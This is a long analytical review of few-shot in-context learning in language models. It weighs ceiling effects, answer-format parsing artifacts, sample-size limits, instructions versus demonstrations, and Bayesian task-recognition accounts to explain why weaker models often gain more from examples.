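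The study tested eight Llama models, the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3, each as a base model and as an instruction-tuned one. The models were given 1,319 arithmetic problems from GSM8K and 6,703 texts from EZStance, where they had to decide whether the writer was in favour of a given target, against it or neutral. The prompts had almost no instruction, and the few-shot versions included eight examples.

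Whether a question falls in the middle zone depends on which demonstrations the model sees. To get close to the best possible choice, the researchers built "oracle demonstrations" for each question. They gathered candidates by similarity search and added some dissimilar examples at random. They first chose the candidate that most raised the model's probability of answering correctly, then repeatedly added the one that raised it most in combination with those already chosen, until the prompt was full.

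With oracle demonstrations, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B did about as well on GSM8K as the two 70B models. Ordinary retrieval scored about 20 points below the oracle on average across the two tasks. Cui and Sachan conclude that most of the potential of in-context learning remains unused. They call the oracle figure a lower bound because a more thorough search could find better examples.

The oracle overstates what demonstrations can do in practice, however, because it selects examples by using the correct answer, which a real user does not have. In a task with three possible answers, the search can succeed just by choosing examples with the right label, even if the model does not understand the text. Methods that choose examples without knowing the answer therefore cannot close all of the 20-point gap. The zones still matched how hard the questions were to learn. During fine-tuning on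 GSM8K, Llama 3 8B had the most trouble with questions it had failed both with and without demonstrations, less with those it had solved only with demonstrations, and least with those it had solved without them.

The study also measured how often retrieved demonstrations turned right answers into wrong ones. For the worst-affected models, the loss from these changes reached 14 points on GSM8K and 18 on EZStance. The instruction-tuned Llama 2 models, which were among the weaker ones, were especially vulnerable. For Llama 3 70B, the harm outweighed the benefit. Examples can thus mislead weak models as well as strong ones. Some of these changes may have little to do with the content of the examples, because almost any change to the prompt alters some borderline answers. Comparing them with the changes caused by harmless rewordings of the zero-shot prompt would show how many.

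### A formula for the effect on each question

Cui and Sachan tried to predict from the question and the model alone whether demonstrations will help. They used item response theory, which exam designers use to separate pupils' ability from the difficulty of questions. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes how researchers apply the theory to language models, treating models as test-takers and benchmark questions as exam items. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − d), where θ is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88% and −2 becomes 12%.

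Suppose that, in this simple version, demonstrations add 0.81 to θ − d for every model, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.25. A model with a 40% chance on some question rises to 60%, while one with a 90% chance rises by only 5 points and one with a 5% chance by only 6. The same benefit therefore produces the largest gains in the middle of the scale and small ones at both ends. Mistral 7B's jump on the news texts, from near the bottom of the scale to above 50%, is much larger than this benefit would produce, which suggests that something other than the difficulty of the articles held the model back.

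Cui and Sachan use a richer version:

```
P(correct) = σ(θ·α − d + g × θ′·α′)
```

θ is a list of 32 numbers that describe the model's skills, and α is a matching list for the skills the question requires. θ·α multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, so it is high when the model has the skills the question needs. Similarly, θ′·α′ combines the model's ability to learn from demonstrations with how much demonstrations can help with the question. The switch g is 1 if the prompt contains demonstrations and 0 if it doesn't. A small neural network calculates d, α and α′ from the text of the question, so the formula also works for questions that no model has answered.

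The formula does not use the examples in the prompt, yet it predicted the results on GSM8K fairly well. Its score is the chance that it ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. On prompts with examples, it scored 0.82 for GSM8K and 0.66 for EZStance. Which examples the prompt contains seems to matter more for success on EZStance, a stance task, than on GSM8K.

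The fitted values help test for a ceiling effect because the terms inside σ have no upper limit. If a ceiling explained the whole difference, the push from demonstrations would be unrelated to how well the model could do without them. On EZStance, the push was larger for questions the model found harder. On GSM8K, it was larger for questions the model could nearly solve or already solved, with correlations between +0.07 and +0.53. The EZStance result needs some caution because the formula estimates both terms from the same answers, so an error in one forces an opposite error in the other, as with the gain and the zero-shot score. The oracle may also contribute to the result, since choosing examples with the known answer helps most where the model was going to be wrong.

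The zones also differ from model to model. For each pair of models, the researchers counted the questions that both had in a given zone and divided by the smaller model's count for that zone. On GSM8K, pairs of models shared on average 84% of the questions they solved without demonstrations but only 58% of those they solved only with demonstrations. Two models with the same accuracy, and so the same headroom, may therefore have quite different prospects of improving with examples. The middle zone was narrow both in the instruction-tuned Llama 2 7B, which had plenty of headroom, and in the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B.

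Cui and Sachan added demonstrations only when the formula predicted that the model would probably fail without them and succeed with them. With suitable probability thresholds, this method was at least as accurate as adding demonstrations to every question for six of the eight models, and it used fewer tokens. It worked best for the two instruction-tuned models just mentioned, which were often misled by retrieved examples. The advantage may be smaller on new questions, because they tried 99 values for each threshold on a validation set of about 130 GSM8K problems and seem to report accuracies on those same problems.

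### Harder questions and strong models with headroom left

If a strong model gains little only because of the ceiling, it should gain more on harder questions. On Ovcharov's court-facts task, no model scored above 39% without demonstrations, so all had plenty of room to improve, yet the gains were much smaller than on the news texts. Room to improve is evidently not enough to produce gains. But this is a poor test of whether the ceiling hid a benefit on the news texts, because the court demonstrations were heavily shortened and may have given the models no useful information. A fair test would make the questions harder while keeping the demonstrations equally informative.

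MATH, a set of competition problems well beyond school arithmetic, comes closer to this. Cheng and colleagues tested strong models on it, using improved worked solutions written by other capable models as examples. The models usually did better with these than with the standard examples, but little or no better than with no examples.

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, measured the link between headroom and improvement in prompt optimisers, programs that repeatedly rewrite a prompt to seek a higher score. They used logs from five models and eleven benchmarks. Over 2,095 revisions, the rank correlation between the headroom before a revision and the improvement it brought was 0.047, and they concluded that ceiling effects were only a minor contributor. The low correlation is striking because noise in the starting score would have pushed it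 upwards.

This is weaker evidence about demonstrations, however. The revisions changed instructions as well as examples, and an optimiser tries many changes that don't help any model, however much room there is for improvement. The study's separate estimates for demonstrations are also unstable. In arithmetic, where starting accuracy averaged 97%, an increase in the number of examples was associated with a gain 32 points higher, while an increase in GPT-4o's rating of the examples was associated with a gain only 1.7 points higher.

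Comparing models with the same starting score is cleaner because they have equal room to improve on any scale. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B started within two points of each other on Ovcharov's news texts, yet their gains differed by as much as 17 points. A ceiling cannot produce that difference. The cause is less clear because the models differ in developer, size and training. Models that read images also diverged from equal starting scores on a task that was hard for all of them, counting the legs of animals in edited pictures. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, the 4B and 27B versions of Qwen3.5 both scored 30.0% without demonstrations. With sixteen demonstrations, the smaller model fell to 25.9% and the larger one rose to 46.6%.

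A ceiling effect also does not easily explain why some strong models got worse with examples when they had room to improve. In Ruan and colleagues' test of marking reasoning steps, InternVL2.5 78B and GPT-4o lost points, although both started with F1 scores of 74 or below. On ordinary images, where larger vision-language models score too high to improve much, Qwen3-VL 32B had 13 points of headroom but lost 1.6 points with sixteen demonstrations, a smaller decline.

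The most recent systems with room to improve are video models, which take solved examples as clips and images. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) compares two of them, Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5, on tasks such as estimating depth and solving mazes. On several tasks Seedance 2.5, the weaker model, starts close to 100% error, the score for leaving the input unchanged, and the first example reduces its error more than Omni's. But with further examples Omni 1.1 improves more consistently and reaches a lower error on most of the tasks, while Seedance 2.5 is more likely to mix up one example with another.

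## Can the scoring or the baseline produce the difference?

Mistral 7B scored worse than guessing on the Ukrainian news texts. This can happen when a model always chooses a rare category or when many of its replies don't count as answers. Ovcharov did not publish the share of invalid replies for any model in the results.

### Right answers that score as wrong

On most benchmarks, a short program called a parser looks in each reply for an answer in the expected form and compares it with the correct one. If it finds no answer, the reply counts as wrong. Suppose a model must sort the article about the aircraft maker into one of four categories. It might reply "Finance", or "This story concerns the stock market", or start an explanation and reach the length limit before it names a category. All three replies count as wrong, just as "Sports" would, though the model may have understood the article.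 One solved example ending in "Category: Business" can correct all three without teaching the model anything about news.

Format failures also lower a model's zero-shot score, which makes the model look weak, and a demonstration that removes them then produces a large gain. A test can therefore show weaker models gaining more even if the models differ only in how they write their answers.

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much of a gain can come from format. They gave 28 open-weight models questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks, and asked for the final answer inside a box, written in mathematical typesetting code. Strict scoring accepted a correct answer only in that box, while content scoring also accepted it elsewhere in the reply. Five demonstrations raised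 average accuracy by 21.7 points under strict scoring and by 1.4 under content scoring. The share of replies in the required format rose from 56% to 99%, so most of the apparent gain came from models putting their answers in the box. Human raters checked 215 replies that only content scoring had accepted and judged 98.1% of them correct, so content scoring was not too generous.

Strong models can fail on format too. Qwen3.5 122B, one of six larger models in the study, usually answered GSM8K questions with the number but no box. Whether it counts as weaker or stronger than the median smaller model therefore depends on the scoring rule. Its strict zero-shot accuracy was 11.4%, compared with a median of 27.9% for the 29 smaller models, but its content score was 40.2%, compared with their median of 28.7%.

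### Five models on English news

Dwivedi and Soni tested the five models on sorting 200 English news articles from AG News, giving each model 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 demonstrations. They limited each reply to 20 tokens. The table gives macro F1 scores. Its last row shows the scores for Llama 3.3 70B before they corrected their parser.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
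| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, first parser | 0.796 | 0.542 | 0.366 | 0.304 | 0.256 | 0.513 |

Dwivedi and Soni describe four patterns. Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini, small proprietary models from Google and OpenAI, start high and gain at most 0.036 and 0.052, which could be chance. Llama 3.1 8B starts low and improves sharply with one example. Llama 4 Scout does best with no examples, and its score rises and falls as more are added. Llama 3.3 70B, the strongest model without examples, drops steeply with two and then recovers only partly. Three of the four patterns contain a single model, so they describe these models more than they classify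 models in general. Dwivedi and Soni explain the patterns partly by the strength of each model's prior. But they call Scout's prior weak and GPT-4o-mini's strong, even though Scout scored higher without examples.

The 8B model's jump probably comes from the answer format, because a single example shows only one category and cannot teach a model where the borders between four categories lie. Dwivedi and Soni reach the same conclusion, but they infer it from the recovery, since they published parsing failures by number of examples only for the 70B model. Format doesn't easily explain why the 8B model's score fell back to 0.553 with eight examples. Dwivedi and Soni blame the length of the prompt, but eight short news items fill a tiny part of the 128,000 tokens this model can read.

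Their effect size for the 8B model's improvement, a Cohen's d of 10.98, is implausible. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual results, and a value of 0.8 counts as large. They attribute the extreme value to near-zero variation in the model's zero-shot results, but the results of a model that is right about half the time vary almost as much as possible. Treating each answer as right or wrong gives a d of about 0.8. Their confidence intervals suggest that they divided by the uncertainty in the F1 score instead, which would give about 12. The improvement, from 0.525 to 0.866 with two examples, is still far too large to be chance.

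### Why did the 70B model lose so much?

Part of the loss that Dwivedi and Soni first saw came from their parser. It found no category in 19.5% of the 70B model's replies without examples and in 76% with five. Five examples therefore seemed to lower the F1 score by 0.54, and the corrected parser reduced the loss to 0.12. (Cheng and colleagues found an answer-extraction error in the scoring of GSM8K as well.)

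The first parser, as Dwivedi and Soni print it, searches the whole reply for each category name and ignores capitalization. It would have found "World" in the failed reply they give as typical, which names the category after a long explanation. That reply is also longer than the stated limit of 20 tokens, so the model could not have finished it. The code, the limit or the sample reply must differ from their description.

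The corrected parser accepts the first category name in a reply, but "world" and "business" are also ordinary words. If the limit cuts a reply off after "This article is about a business dispute", the parser records Business, even if the model would have chosen another category. A failure rate near zero therefore does not prove that the remaining loss, 0.27 with two examples, comes from real mistakes in classifying the news.

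Dwivedi and Soni propose that one or two examples make a strong model deliberate about them and write longer, less precise replies, and that further examples bring back the short format. They did not test this, and their figures fit it poorly. The first parser's failures, which they attribute to long replies, were most common with three and five examples, when replies should have been getting shorter again.

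The labels missing from the shorter prompts may also have played a part. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) found that small base models treat the labels in the demonstrations as the complete list of possible answers. When all eight examples carried the same wrong label, six models of up to 8 billion parameters scored 12% or less. If this caused the 70B model's loss, one example should have hurt more than two, but it hurt less. Eight examples, two per category, should also have removed the problem, but the model still scored 0.126 below its zero-shot result. Scores for each category at each number of examples would help settle the matter, but Dwivedi and Soni published category scores only as averages over all six prompts.

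The same model did not lose nearly as much in other news tests. On the 204 Ukrainian texts, it lost 2.5 points in Ovcharov's twelve-model comparison. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) ran it on the same texts through Amazon's cloud service, with one example per category, and it gained 3.4 points. Neither change was statistically significant. The 27-point loss therefore seems to depend on the particular examples or scoring in the English test. Examples that cover every category can still lower scores. In the cloud test, Llama 4 Maverick lost 8.4 points on average across four Slavic languages, and the loss was significant in each.

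### When examples stop a model from reasoning

Models also copy the length of the answers in the prompt. In arithmetic, short example answers can lower accuracy, because many models would otherwise write out their working, even when the prompt asks for the answer alone.

Ariel and colleagues compared two ways to get a direct answer. They either requested one, by telling the model to give only the final answer, or forced one, by also writing the opening of the answer box into the reply and stopping the model after 16 more tokens, which left no room for reasoning. They tested both methods with and without five demonstrations, each a question with its answer and no working. On GSM8K, averaged over 29 models, the demonstrations lowered accuracy by 5.67 points when answers were requested and raised it by 2.87 points when they were forced.

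The two methods give changes of opposite sign because their zero-shot scores differ. Without examples, the models averaged about 33% on request and about 25% when forced, because many of them reasoned anyway when answering on request. Replies longer than 16 tokens made up 43.7% of the total, and 63% of a sample of these contained reasoning. With five bare answers in the prompt, the share of long replies fell to 4.0%. Adding the measured changes to the zero-shot averages gives about 28% accuracy with examples under both methods. On request, the examples therefore removed the benefit of unrequested reasoning, which was larger than the improvement the examples gave.

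This matters most for models that reason without being asked. On the question about twelve pens at three for £2, a model that would have worked out four sets at £2 each may instead copy the examples and guess a price, while a model that would have guessed anyway still guesses. The effect of examples tended to change sign between the two methods for the models whose long replies dropped most, although the correlation was moderate (0.44, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.75). For 181 of the 406 possible pairs of models, which model gained more from the examples depended on the method.

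Some strong models often reason at length without being asked. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba and the most accurate of the study's 36 models on mathematics, wrote long replies to 76% of the GSM8K questions with its reasoning mode off. Answer-only demonstrations could greatly lower such a model's score, and the drop would look like proof that strong models don't benefit from examples. But Ariel and colleagues did not test Qwen4-Max with demonstrations, and model size did not predict how often models gave long replies. Llama 3.1 70B gave them to 41% of the questions, while Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, gave them to fewer than 1%.

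Their main results measure how much accuracy models gain when the prompt tells them to reason step by step without any examples, so they do not show the benefit of examples. In about one in five pairs of models, changing the direct-answer baseline changed which model gained more from reasoning.

### The order and choice of examples

Researchers in early work on GPT-3 changed its accuracy by tens of points just by reordering the examples, according to *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Li, Wang and colleagues found milder effects when they tested ten sets of examples, in ten orders each, on open models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and the small GPT-5 nano. Accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 2.0 points when only the order changed and 2.3 when only the examples changed. On AG News, the dataset that Dwivedi and Soni used, both figures were about 2.7.

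The small gains of Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini could therefore be due in large part to a lucky choice of examples, especially since each is the best of five results. The 70B model's loss with two examples is about ten times the standard deviation, but two-example prompts that leave out half the categories may vary more than the balanced eight-example prompts that Li and colleagues tested on AG News.

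### Five questions out of 204

The number of test questions limits what a small change can show. Llama 3.3 70B's loss on the Ukrainian news texts, from 119 right answers to 114, is an example. Both prompts used the same questions, so only the answers that changed between right and wrong carry information about the difference. Ovcharov does not report how many there were. Suppose that 20 right answers became wrong and 15 wrong answers became right. The standard error of the change, its typical error from the choice of questions, is then:

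```
standard error = √(20 + 15 − (20 − 15)²/204) / 204 ≈ 0.029
```

The standard error of the difference is 2.9 points, larger than the 2.5-point loss. The 95% interval runs from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 3. Treating the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions would raise the standard error to 4.9 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question for this reason.

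Ovcharov used McNemar's test, which also counts only the changed answers. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the formula as (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), where b and c are the numbers of changes in each direction. With 20 and 15 the result is 16/35, or 0.46, and significance at the usual 5% level requires at least 3.84. A net loss of five questions can never be significant at that level, because the largest possible result is 3.2, when five answers become wrong and none become right.

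If 17% of answers change, as in this example, a test needs about 2,200 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5-point loss. Most of the comparisons described so far used a few hundred questions.

### A fair test

A fair comparison would use a zero-shot prompt that describes the answer format as fully as the examples do. A third prompt could contain examples from an unrelated task with answers in the same format, so that any further gain from the real examples would come from their content. The researchers would score every reply both strictly and by content, publish the share of unreadable replies for each model, and check by hand a sample of replies where the two scores disagree.

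They would also let the models reason either under every prompt, with enough tokens to finish, or under none. Requesting an answer suits a study of what ordinary users would see. To study what examples add when the model cannot write out its reasoning, they could force an answer by starting the model's reply, although this can itself change how the model answers. Ariel and colleagues ran both versions, which covers both cases. Counting reply lengths takes almost no extra work.

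The number of examples should be a multiple of the number of categories, so that each category appears equally often. In *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026), for example, the three-example prompts for a six-category task always omit the most common category. The researchers would draw about ten sets of examples, shuffle each one, and use several wordings of the zero-shot prompt. They would rank the models on one half of the questions and measure the gains on the other, to avoid regression to the mean.

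To show that examples help a weak model more than a strong one, researchers would calculate how much the examples changed each model's score on each question, then test the difference between the two models' changes. Finding a significant gain only for the weak model isn't enough, because the two gains may still be too close to tell apart. If the two models' changes are unrelated, testing the difference takes about twice as many questions as testing one model's gain, or roughly 4,500 for a difference of 2.5 points. For more than two models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a single analysis of all the scores, which can also account for related questions, such as several about the same passage.

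With 4,500 questions, ten sets of examples and ten zero-shot wordings, each model would answer 90,000 prompts. Ariel and colleagues sent more than 550,000 prompts to each of their six larger models. The questions would have to be hard enough that the strongest models could still improve, and the models would have to include some of the best available in late 2026.

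## What do demonstrations tell a model that a stronger one already knows?

An instruction can state the task, the labels and the answer format in a sentence or two. It is harder to write a rule for doubtful cases, such as whether news of a chipmaker's profits belongs under business or technology, but a strong model has often learned that rule from its training text.

This suggests that strong models gain less because they already have the information in the examples, either from the instruction or from training. Researchers have tested this idea by changing one kind of information at a time.

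### What an instruction can replace

Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, split the gain from demonstrations into three parts. They first sorted every reply into one of three groups. Some replies give a label outside the allowed set, such as "Finance" in the news task. Others give an allowed label in a form that the scoring program misses, such as "Sci-Tech". The rest give a label that the program can read, whether right or wrong. Only readable replies can score, so the three parts add up to the whole gain:

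```
gain = label-set part       (outside the set → right, minus the reverse)
     + format part          (unreadable → right, minus the reverse)
     + discrimination part  (readable but wrong → right, minus the reverse)
```

The team tested four instruction-tuned models from 2023 on nine classification datasets, with five random demonstrations in each prompt. The label-set and format parts were positive throughout and made up a large share of the gain. Discrimination, the part that reflects better judgement, was the smallest and least stable. It was negative for at least one model on every dataset, and for all four on AG News, a set of English news articles. Among readable answers, the examples corrected many but made about as many correct ones wrong.

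Long and colleagues then listed the allowed labels in the instruction and left out the examples. Every reply from the two OpenAI models became readable. For all the models except Llama 2 13B, the fuller instruction raised average accuracy about as much as five demonstrations did. Adding demonstrations to the fuller instruction raised accuracy only a little more.

A weak model may also lack vocabulary, which instructions about labels can't supply. *It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs* (2025) describes a test of topic classification in languages that are rare in training data. The prompt included a similar text in both the test language and English, without its topic label. This helped in languages where the models had low zero-shot scores, and the benefit shrank as those scores rose. Here the models lacked vocabulary rather than information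 about the task.

### Base models and chat models

If examples mostly replace instructions, they should matter less to models trained to follow instructions. In *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Gautam and colleagues (2024) compared two base models, XGLM 7.5B and Llama 2 13B, with three chat models, Llama 2-Chat 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They tested the models on nine datasets covering 56 languages, with zero to eight examples in each prompt. Improvements levelled off after two to four examples, and on several classification tasks the base models did much worse with examples than without.

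The way the team scored classification may explain part of that result. For base models, they took the allowed label with the highest probability, so a base model could not give an invalid answer even without examples. Chat models had to write out their answers, so only their answers could have formatting errors for demonstrations to fix.

Base and chat models differed most clearly when the researchers replaced the correct answers in the demonstrations with random ones. In classification, this did little harm to any model. On XQuAD, where the model answers questions from a passage, random answers lowered XGLM's score by 24.6 points and that of the base version of Llama 2 by 26.7, but lowered the chat models' scores by only 5.5 to 9.6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that chat models mainly learn the format from demonstrations, while base models also learn something about the task.

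They then rewrote the chat models' instructions to specify the form of the answer more closely. On the two question-answering tests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better with the new instructions and no examples than with the old instructions and four examples. Llama 2-Chat, the weakest of the three, still needed examples in most languages. The new instructions also changed how much it mattered whether the examples were correct, as shown by these F1 scores (multiplied by 100) on XQuAD with four examples.

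| Model | Old instructions, correct answers | Old, corrupted | New instructions, correct answers | New, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 38.9 | 33.0 | 43.8 | 38.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.2 | 62.7 | 72.2 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4 | 73.2 | 63.6 | 79.3 | 79.8 |

With the new instructions, GPT-4 did as well with corrupted answers as with correct ones, while Llama 2-Chat's performance dropped nearly as much as before. The order of the models fits the idea that stronger ones get less from the examples. But the comparison covers only three models and one run of GPT-4, and these public tests may have been in the models' training data, in which case the prompt only had to cue a task from that data.

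Later studies agree only in part. In the 2026 experiment by Ariel and colleagues, most of the gain from demonstrations likewise came from the answer format. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025), however, shows that examples do not reliably get models to use the right format. Three demonstrations raised the share of acceptable answers for 12 of 20 instruction-tuned models, with no steady trend by size. In the Qwen family, they helped the 1.5B, 3B, 32B and 72B models but not the 0.5B, 7B and 14B models.

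Examples don't always make up for missing instruction tuning. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B performed near chance on Banking77, a set of bank customers' queries, with one to five examples per category. It improved between 50 and 70 examples per category but stayed far behind the instruction-tuned version. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) argues, contrary to Zhang and colleagues, that base models rely less on examples because they already do well without them. Its evidence is mixed, since across five base models and two sets of calculation problems, worked solutions raised the score in five of ten cases and lowered it in the other five.

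### Random labels

The idea that examples mostly remind a model of what it has already learned comes in large part from a 2022 experiment. Min and colleagues kept the example texts but drew their labels at random, so a positive film review might be labeled "negative". They used 16 demonstrations per prompt and tested six models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, though the two largest models were tested on only six of the datasets. Random labels lowered scores by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and no model's average fell by more than about 5 points.

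Other changes lowered accuracy more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences, accuracy typically fell by 3 to 16 points. When they replaced the labels with random English words, it fell by 5 to 16 points in the usual set-up, where a model picks the likeliest label. Prompts that listed only texts or only labels, without pairing them, performed about the same as prompts with no demonstrations, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that the models had learned the rules in training and that the examples helped bring them out. They also guessed that instructions serve largely the same purpose, and the later experiments with fuller instructions support this.

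This result has limits. Even in the original study, some losses were larger than the average suggests. Random labels lowered one 6-billion-parameter model's score by nearly 14 points on a set of financial news. Flipping every label does more harm than randomizing them. Min and colleagues also tried at most 32 examples, while Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, tested up to 128 on five models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4. With random labels, the error rate fell at first and then rose as more examples were added, well before any such rise with true labels.

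Long and colleagues showed why a few wrong labels in the demonstrations do little harm. When they replaced every label with a wrong one, the share of readable replies hardly changed, but the part of the gain that came from better discrimination between labels fell sharply. Wrong labels still show a model the label set and the format, which accounted for most of the benefit in their tests.

### Task recognition and task learning

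In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) distinguished two ways examples can help. In task recognition, a model identifies a familiar task from the example texts and labels, then applies what it learned in training. In task learning, it learns a new rule from the pairs of texts and labels. Ordinary demonstrations allow both, so the team built two kinds of prompt to separate them.

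The first kind used random labels, so the examples could only help a model recognize the task. The second replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and removed all description of the task. The researchers drew a new assignment for every test question, so a positive review might be "1" in one prompt and "0" in the next. A model could succeed only by working out the assignment from the examples. The researchers tested 14 base models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification datasets.

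Accuracy with random labels varied little with model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. With abstract labels, accuracy barely changed in small models as examples were added, but it rose steeply in large ones. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with the real ones. Pan and colleagues concluded that models of all sizes can recognise tasks, but task learning appears only in large ones.

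Marinescu and colleagues dispute the second half of that conclusion. Abstract labels mean nothing to a model before it sees examples, so it starts near chance. A small model may learn from the examples and still not outperform one given meaningful labels. In their own tests with class names of varying quality, Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters all improved with more examples as long as the zero-shot score was above a threshold, though the small ones improved more slowly. The original experiment also described the task in the random-label prompts but not in the abstract-label prompts, so comparing the two mixes the effect of the labels with that of the description.

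*AudioICL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for models that take sound as input, still uses this distinction and attributes most earlier successes with audio examples to task recognition. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, followed models through training and found that task recognition and task learning competed, and that models did worse with examples when the competition was stronger.

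If a strong model already recognizes the task from the instruction, examples that only identify the task add nothing, which could explain its small gains. But the larger models in these experiments gained more from examples of an unfamiliar rule, which require task learning rather than recognition.

### Examples as evidence about the task

A mathematical account of recognition treats the examples as evidence. In Bayesian inference, a reasoner starts with a prior probability for each possibility and updates it according to how well that possibility predicts the evidence. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applies this to language models. To predict how a document continues, a model has to work out what kind of document it is. After "Marie Curie was", a biography might give her nationality or her profession. If the prompt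 first says that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, nationality becomes much more probable, and GPT-3's most likely next word is "Polish".

In simplified form, the account says:

```
P(answer | prompt) = sum over all tasks of
                     P(task | prompt) × P(answer | task, question)
```

Demonstrations change the first factor, the probability that the prompt belongs to a given task. The second factor describes how the model answers once the task is fixed. Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, such a predictor makes the best possible predictions if three conditions hold. The model must reproduce its training distribution exactly, the task must occur in that distribution, and each example must carry enough information about the task to outweigh the prompt's difference from real documents, which rarely jump from Einstein to Gandhi.

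They also trained small models on artificial text generated from five hidden patterns. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but the models failed on patterns missing from the training text. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) stresses that this is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. Later work, such as *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), has still extended the account to practical models.

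Lin and Lee added task learning to the account. In their model, the training data contains groups of similar tasks. The first few examples mostly change how probable each group is, which amounts to recognition. Many examples also move the estimate of the task itself towards the rule in the prompt, which amounts to learning. Early examples can therefore lead a language model to a familiar but wrong task. When Lin and Lee gave GPT-3.5 an English question about the colour of apples, its Korean translation and a second question about bananas, it answered in Korean that bananas are yellow instead of translating the second question.

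Arithmetic experiments show models shifting from recognizing a familiar task to learning a new one. Lin and Lee gave a GPT-3.5 model examples of an invented operation that adds one to the sum, such as 1 @ 5 = 7 and 2 @ 10 = 13. After three examples, the model assigned 93% probability to 5 @ 8 = 13, the ordinary sum. After 30 more examples, it assigned 66% to the correct answer, 14. In a similar test, GPT-4 gave the ordinary sum 25% of the time with no examples and 66% with two, even though the examples contradicted ordinary addition. With 16 examples, it followed the new rule 83% of the time.

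### Two examples, two models

The effect of each example is easy to calculate using odds. A probability of 0.1 is odds of 1 to 9, and a probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. If each demonstration is three times as likely under the intended task as under the alternatives, one demonstration multiplies the odds of the intended task by 3, and two multiply them by 9. The table shows the result for a weak model with a prior of 0.1 and a strong one with a prior of 0.9. Its last column assumes that each example favours a wrong task by the same factor.

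| Prior probability of the intended task | After two helpful examples | After two misleading examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (weak model) | 0.5 | 0.012 |
| 0.9 (strong model) | 0.988 | 0.5 |

Helpful examples raise the weak model's probability by 40 points and the strong model's by about 9. Misleading examples lower the strong model's probability by 40 points and the weak model's by about 9. So the account predicts small gains and large losses for strong models, even though both models weigh the evidence the same way. Two more helpful examples would raise the weak model's probability to 0.9, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that improvements level off after two to four examples.

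The prior in the table can include the effect of the instruction. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) treats a shared instruction as one piece of evidence, however often the prompt repeats it, and each new example as another. An instruction that multiplies the odds by 81 has the same effect as four examples that each multiply them by 3, and raises a model's probability from 0.1 to 0.9. A model that gets nothing from the same instruction stays at 0.1, so the examples have to provide all the evidence. This is one way to describe the difference between GPT-4 and Llama 2-Chat in the multilingual study.

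### Where the account falls short

The table gives the probability that a model has identified the task, which differs from accuracy because a model can identify a task and still be unable to do it. Suppose that the weak model answers 70% of questions correctly when it has the right task, the strong model 95%, and both 25% otherwise, as if guessing among four labels. Two helpful examples then raise the weak model's accuracy from 29.5% to 47.5%, a gain of 18 points, compared with 40 points for its probability of identifying the task. They raise the strong model's accuracy from 88.0% to 94.1%. The strong model still gains less, but under these assumptions the weak one cannot pass 70%, however many examples it sees.

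Marinescu and colleagues' smallest model seems to have reached such a limit. With good class names and three categories, Llama 3.2 1B started at 58% and levelled off at 62%, while the 70B model went from 84% to 87%. The small model still got more than a third of the questions wrong, probably because it had identified the task but lacked the skill to do better. Researchers can't confirm this from accuracy alone, so they need a separate measure of whether a model has recognised the task.

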